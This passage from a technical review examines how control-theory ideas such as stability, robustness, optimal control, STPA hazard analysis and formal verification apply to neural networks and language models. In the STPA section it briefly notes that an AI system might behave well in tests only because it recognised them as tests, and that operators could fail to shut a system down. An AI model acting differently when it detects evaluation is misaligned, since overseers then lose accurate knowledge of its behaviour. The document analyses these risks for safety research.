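Ullrich and colleagues start from the history of control, in which engineers first defined terms such as stability and robustness in general, then worked out tests for particular kinds of system. They argue that AI researchers have mostly skipped the general definitions. Researchers have instead borrowed single concepts from control and applied them to selected networks, which gives the developer of a different system little to build on.

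They cite five works as examples of such borrowing. Four are control methods from earlier sections: Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive filter, Berberich and colleagues' data-driven predictive control, Chang and colleagues' neural Lyapunov functions, and Pauli and colleagues' Lipschitz training. The fifth is a survey of multi-task learning, in which one model learns several tasks. Its inclusion looks like a mistake, since they also cite it for multi-task learning. Berberich and colleagues' method doesn't analyse a neural network either, but the other three works and most of the research since 2017 fit the description.

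Ullrich and colleagues call their alternative *data control*. It describes every AI system by P(Y|X), the probability of each output Y given the input X, so engineers don't need to look inside the network. They postulate that this relation changes over time at a rate

dP(Y|X)/dt = F(inputs, causes, hidden variables, interventions, context, task, environment, time).

They give no formula for F. The equation therefore can't predict anything, but it can serve as a checklist of influences that a developer should consider and document. It leads to three classes of system:

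- In a *static* system, P(Y|X) never changes. Ordinary feedforward networks and many object detectors belong here.
- In a *non-stationary* system, P(Y|X) changes with context that arrives in the current input, but the system has no internal memory.
- In a *dynamic* system, P(Y|X) depends on an internal memory h that each input updates, h(t+1) = g(h(t), X(t)). Recurrent networks are the standard example.

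A system's class affects how engineers should test and monitor it. They can test static and non-stationary systems one input at a time, but must test a dynamic system together with its history. When monitoring a static system, they can treat any change in P(Y|X) as a fault, whereas a non-stationary system's P(Y|X) should change with its context.

### Transformers and the loop around them

Ullrich and colleagues classify the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, as non-stationary. Its attention layers adjust to each input sequence, but nothing inside the network carries over to the next sequence. This is correct for a single pass, but a language model makes one pass for every token it writes. Across these passes, the text so far, which Bhargava and colleagues treat as the system's state, meets Ullrich and colleagues' definition of a memory because it stores the effects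 of earlier steps and every step updates it.

Their examples are also inconsistent. They count autoregressive models, which feed earlier outputs back in, as systems with memory, and they give PlanT, a transformer that plans a car's path, as an example of a dynamic system. They do warn engineers to examine the specific architecture instead of relying on labels such as "transformer".

Putting a system in the wrong class can lead to the wrong tests. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 1.1. In tests on single inputs, its output is always within 10 percent of its input. But if each output becomes the next input, the value grows 117-fold in 50 steps.

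Whether a system is static or non-stationary depends on what the engineer counts as the input. A network that multiplies two numbers, c and x, is static if both are inputs. If c counts as context, the relation between x and the output changes with c, so the same network is non-stationary. A transformer is also static if its whole text counts as the input. The classes therefore apply to a description of a system more than to the network itself. For safety, that description needs to include the loop in which the network will run.

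### Two meanings of stability

In machine learning, "stability" often refers to how a model behaves when it moves to a new environment. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, give the example of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It learned from hospital records that patients with asthma were less likely to die, because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care. The research was meant to help decide whom to admit, and the association is dangerously wrong for patients who are still at home.

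Suppose that 20 percent of asthma patients die without intensive care and 5 percent die with it, while 10 percent of other patients die in ordinary wards. If the hospital sends all asthma patients to intensive care and nobody else, its records show death rates of 5 percent for asthma patients and 10 percent for other patients.

Let Y be the true outcome and Z the recorded features. Subbaswamy and colleagues call the distribution P(Y|Z) *stable* if

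P₁(Y|Z) = P₂(Y|Z)

for any two of the environments under consideration. They also prove a way to check this. The engineer draws a graph of causes and marks every arrow that may differ between environments, such as the one from asthma to intensive care. The distribution is stable if Z carries no information about Y along a path with a marked arrow, and if the mechanism that produces Y does not change. In the pneumonia case, adding intensive care to the features blocks the troublesome path. Stability has a cost, however. A model that uses the unstable association can be more accurate on average, as long as environments don't differ too much.

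This property is independent of stability in the control sense. For example, the rule u = −0.5x, applied to the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), shrinks the state to 0.7 of its value at each step. At a second site, where the coefficient is 1.3 instead of 1.2, the same rule shrinks the state to 0.8 of its value. Both loops return to equilibrium, but the relation between one state and the next differs between the sites, so it is not stable in Subbaswamy and colleagues' sense. The relation x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) is stable in their sense if it holds at every site, but the state grows without limit.

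Control engineers would call the first loop's tolerance of a changed coefficient "robustness". Ullrich and colleagues use the term the same way and reserve "stability" for systems with memory. This distinction removes a source of confusion, but their formal definitions create new problems.

### Testing the definitions

**Robustness.** The developer lists influences that should not matter, such as sensor noise or the camera's mounting angle, with a permitted range for each. The system is robust if P(Y|X) is the same for any two combinations of values within these ranges. The equation looks like Subbaswamy and colleagues', but Y is now the system's output instead of the true outcome. A deterministic network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, so it satisfies the equation even if fog makes its outputs useless. The definition constrains such a network only if X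 stands for the scene in front of the camera rather than the image that reaches the network.

Ullrich and colleagues also infer that a robust system will perform as specified. This doesn't follow even if Y is the true outcome. Suppose a diagnostic model is wrong for 1 percent of younger patients and 20 percent of older ones. If the share of older patients rises from one in ten to half, the model's error rate rises from 2.9 to 10.5 percent, even though the relation between features and disease hasn't changed.

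**Sensitivity.** Some influences should change the output. A car's model of its own motion, for instance, should react to a heavier load. Let D(P₁‖P₂) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the influence changes by an amount δ larger than a threshold τ, the definition requires

(α − ε)δ/τ < D(P₁‖P₂) < (α + ε)δ/τ,

where the developer chooses α and ε. With τ = 50 kg, α = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, an extra 100 kg must produce a divergence between 0.3 and 0.5. Now suppose the model's output follows a bell curve of fixed width, whose centre moves in proportion to the load. The divergence then grows with the square of the load. If it is 0.4 for 100 kg, it is 1.6 for 200 kg, where the definition permits only 0.6 to 1.0. A perfectly sensible response therefore fails. The definition also ignores the direction of the response, so a planner that reacts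 to a child by steering towards the child could pass.

Ullrich and colleagues define the stability of a dynamic system using D(t), the divergence between P(Y|X) at time t and at the previous step. The system is stable if D(t) never rises, except when the circumstances change. They model this on Lyapunov's condition and treat D(t) as a Lyapunov function. But D(t) measures only how far the behaviour moved in the last step, not its distance from an equilibrium, as a Lyapunov function would.

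Suppose the output follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean moves right by 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on. This meets the definition because D falls at every step, from 0.5 to 0.125 to 0.056, but the mean eventually passes any limit. The definition can also reject a network that is working correctly. A pendulum with friction that starts at rest on one side speeds up before it settles, so a network that tracked it correctly would fail because its early steps grow.

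Ullrich and colleagues also sketch three additions to AI systems. The first would detect unfamiliar inputs and replace them with imagined dangers. If a car loses its vision on a motorway, for example, its planner could prepare for a vehicle merging ahead instead of for oncoming traffic, which would make its emergency stop more predictable. The second would monitor the three properties during use, and the third would compare earlier predictions with what actually happened. Ullrich and colleagues give no algorithms for these additions and leave their implementation and evaluation to future research. They also don't explain how to estimate P(Y|X) from data or how to choose the thresholds, and they prove nothing about systems that meet the definitions.

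### Optimal control for alignment

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that optimal control should be central to *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Perrier names two gaps in current research. Much alignment work consists of observations about specific models, which makes results hard to compare or generalise. Researchers also lack a common scheme for showing where different safeguards act and whether they interfere with each other.

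For the second gap, Perrier proposes an *Alignment Control Stack* of ten layers. The lowest layers cover hardware and software, the middle layers cover training, behaviour and the model's internal workings, and the highest layers cover groups of AI systems and society. Each layer would provide a guarantee to the next, such as a limit on how much it can amplify a disturbance. Multiplying these limits could make the overall bound very loose, as happens when Lipschitz bounds are multiplied across the layers of a neural network.

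A toy model illustrates how two of the layers could interact. Let w be the vector of a model's weights, u the training update, and y a score for its behaviour, such as toxicity:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t), y(t) = cᵀw(t) + v(t).

Here ξ and v are random noise and c is a known vector. The aim is to keep y near a target without large weights or updates. A *Kalman filter* estimates the weights from the noisy scores, and a linear-quadratic regulator computes the update from the estimate. By a classical theorem, designing the two parts separately still gives the optimal combination for linear systems with normally distributed noise.

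This model doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The scores measure only one combination of the weights, cᵀw. Suppose there are two weights, y depends only on the first, and noise with a variance of 0.01 moves the second at every step. After 10,000 steps the second weight has drifted by about 10, and no one can detect this from any record of y. If the noise acts in more than one direction, Perrier's equation for the filter's steady state has no solution. The update rule also omits the target, so it pushes the weights towards zero, but this is easy to fix.

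A more basic objection is that the toy model assumes developers know how the weights determine behaviour, which it represents by c. They don't know this, but they can read every weight of their own network exactly, so they don't need a filter to estimate the weights. In a real network, c exists only as a local approximation. For example, if y = w₁w₂, the linear approximation at (1, 1) predicts that y stays at 1 when the weights move to (3, −1), but y is actually −3 there.

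The linear assumptions give an explicit rule that engineers can analyse, and they show how noise in training affects behaviour. They might describe small adjustments to one model and one score if someone measured c and bounded the error, but they don't support conclusions about a whole training run.

Perrier anticipates the objection that large models are too complex for such methods, and answers that robust and stochastic control are designed to handle uncertainty. But those methods need either a bound on the uncertainty or a probability distribution for it, and neither is available for a language model's behaviour. Perrier also addresses the objection that a system may exploit a badly chosen objective, replying that this affects every kind of optimisation and that worst-case methods can allow for it. However, these methods can allow only for the kinds of exploitation that the designer has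 included in the worst case.

For several interacting AI systems, Perrier uses game theory and coupled equations for each system's best strategy, and acknowledges that these equations may be too hard to solve. Dallas and colleagues already had to approximate the solution to a related equation for a car with eight state variables.

### Control structures without equations

A different tradition applies control ideas without modelling the network mathematically. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which grew out of Nancy Leveson's work on accidents, treats safety as a control problem that includes people and organisations. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, drew on her work to discuss the governance of AI. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use STPA to trace how people could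 lose control of a system that contains AI. The analysis has four steps:

1. Identify the losses to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure: who controls what, through which commands, and with what feedback.
3. For each command, ask how it could be unsafe. Someone might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for the wrong duration.
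4. Work out what could cause each of these failures.

For example, operators may never give the command to shut down an AI system because their business depends on it. They may give the command too late because the system acts faster than they do, or lift it too soon because nothing has gone wrong recently. Barrett and colleagues emphasise the operators' *process model*, meaning their beliefs about how the system works. If the environment changes and monitoring misses it, the operators will keep following procedures that no longer fit. The same happens if the system behaved well in tests only because it recognised them as tests.

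STPA can find accidents in which no component breaks. The F-15's roll oscillation was one, because the pilot, the networks and the dead zone all worked as designed. But STPA can't replace calculation. For the car approaching a wall, it would identify late braking as a hazard, but the formula v²/2 is needed to calculate the last point at which the car can brake and still stop in time.

Barrett and colleagues developed their catalogue of causes for one simple structure, in which people supervise a process that includes AI, and only for the period when the system is in use. They tried it on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to search chats for bomb threats, and found it easy to apply. They didn't compare it with other methods there, and they acknowledge that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find everything. They say it is an open question whether the catalogue would work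 for AI far more capable than its operators.

### Safety standards at CERN

Engineers at the physics laboratory CERN are exploring neural networks for cooling towers, beam steering and the alignment of equipment in the Large Hadron Collider, and have to fit them into an existing safety process. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues report that IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industry, does not cover neural networks for the systems that bring a plant to a safe state. Newer documents, including ISO/PAS 8800 for cars, address machine learning and recommend formal methods where the risk is high.

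These documents also describe how to turn a requirement into something a computer can check. A safety engineer uses a risk analysis to decide that equipment must not overheat. A control engineer makes this precise, for example by requiring that the temperature never exceed 60°C. A specialist in formal methods then writes it as a logical formula, and the three usually have to revise it several times. Fink and colleagues report frequent misunderstandings because each profession has its own terms. This supports Ullrich and colleagues' wish for shared definitions, though CERN needs definitions precise enough for a verifier to use.

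Even a simple requirement can need rewording. In an earlier CERN project, engineers wanted to know whether a network could ever choose a cooling fan speed within a certain range. They had the verifier try to prove the opposite, that the speed always lies outside the range. Any counterexample is then an input that produces a speed within it.

Fink and colleagues compare the main methods for feedforward networks roughly as follows:

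| Method | Can it prove a property? | Large networks | Covers the feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosing the network's outputs | Sometimes | Good | No |
| Exact optimisation | Yes | Poor | No |
| Searching for counterexamples | No, only disprove it | Very good | No |
| Enclosing trajectories | Sometimes | Moderate | Usually for a limited time |
| Lyapunov and barrier functions | Sometimes | Moderate | Yes |
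| General model checking | Yes | Very poor | Yes |

No method does well in every column, and those that cope best with large networks don't cover the loop.

### How far earlier methods fill the gaps

Existing methods cover wider classes of system than Ullrich and colleagues suggest. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter accepts any policy, a single set of quadratic inequalities covers many kinds of network, and α,β-CROWN can check properties of very different architectures. Proofs about the whole control loop remain specialised, partly because Korda's undecidability result rules out a universal test of global stability for any theory that includes ReLU controllers, whatever its definitions.

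Data-driven control largely removes the need for a plant model when the plant is linear and has little noise. For nonlinear plants, engineers must replace the model with another assumption, such as a known Lipschitz constant. Data control makes no such assumption, so it has no basis for extending test results to untested circumstances. This gap is widest for language models, where the "plant" includes the people who read and answer the text. Barrett and colleagues can represent these people in a diagram but cannot include them in a calculation.

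**High-dimensional perception.** According to Fink and colleagues, verifiers can now handle networks with tens of thousands of ReLU neurons and full-sized photographs as inputs. Most of these proofs concern small changes to a single image. They don't show what a car will do on a road, because nobody has a camera model comparable to Yang and colleagues' formula for a laser scanner.

Ullrich and colleagues say that their definitions, unlike the causal approach, suit high-dimensional inputs. The definitions do apply to such inputs in theory, but an exact camera image almost never occurs twice, so nobody can estimate P(Y|X) for it by counting outcomes. Any practical method would have to group similar images in a way that can be justified, and this problem remains almost entirely open.

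Robust controllers and the margins in safety filters can handle distribution shifts of known size, but shifts that nobody has bounded are harder to handle. Developers usually react by retraining with data from the new environment. *Counterfactual Normalization* (2018) contrasts this with preparing for a shift in advance.

Knowing whether the input causes the output or the reverse helps in preparing for a change in the data. If the input causes the output, as a force causes an acceleration, the relation between them stays the same when the mix of inputs changes. In image recognition, the object to be identified causes the picture, so the relation can change with the mix of objects. Suppose a cat and a fox are equally likely to produce a particular blurred picture. If both animals are equally common, the chance that the picture shows a cat is 50 percent, but if cats become nine times as common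 as foxes, it rises to 90 percent.

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) presents a method for estimating how badly a shift could affect a given model, using only existing data. The user chooses what may change, for example how often doctors order a blood test, and what must stay the same, such as the patients' ages and histories. The method then finds the worst subgroup of a chosen size. Suppose half of the patients of every age and history had the test, and the model's average loss is 0.1 with the test and 0.3 without, or 0.2 overall. The worst 60 percent of cases consist of all the untested patients and a fifth of the tested ones, with an average loss of 0.27.

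Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the error of this estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of records. But the method can't assess situations that never occur in the data. In the pneumonia example, the hospital's records contain no asthma patients outside intensive care, so the method can't estimate how such patients would fare.

**Monitoring in use.** Predictive filters and the F-15's safety computer already monitor the system, but they mostly track its state. A theorem's guarantee can also stop applying because one of its assumptions no longer holds, which engineers can sometimes check directly. For example, the guarantee for the earlier loop x(k+1) = 0.7x(k) + w(k) assumes a push w of at most 0.3. If the state goes from 1 to 1.1, the push was 0.4 and the guarantee no longer applies. Ullrich and colleagues propose comparing past predictions with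 measured outcomes, which would extend such checks to learned predictors. This is the most practical part of their proposal, although a long run of good predictions can't rule out a bad one.

### Whether general definitions cost theorems

The borrowed methods were narrow because they proved something, and data control, as Ullrich and colleagues have defined it so far, covers more systems only because it proves nothing about them. But broad theories can also support proofs, and some of the most useful ideas in control are extremely broad. Lyapunov's theorem covers any loop x(k+1) = f(x(k)) with an equilibrium and a suitable function V, and Willems's dissipativity also covers systems with outside disturbances. Both definitions were chosen so that a conclusion follows once someone has checked the conditions, and the narrow methods provide that check for particular systems.

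Data control could follow the same pattern if its stability condition measured the distance to a fixed long-run behaviour instead of the size of the last step. Suppose a language model uses only the last L tokens as context, gives every possible next token a nonzero probability, and generates text indefinitely. Its context then changes as a *Markov chain*, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. Let P(t) be the probability distribution over contexts at step t, and π the distribution that the chain approaches. By a standard theorem, the divergence D(P(t)‖π) never rises, and in this case it falls to zero from every starting context.

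This stability theorem applies to every language model that meets those three conditions, including one that usually writes harmful text. Convergence may also take far longer than any conversation. To prove that a model is safe, someone would still have to define which texts are harmful and bound the probability that the model produces them.
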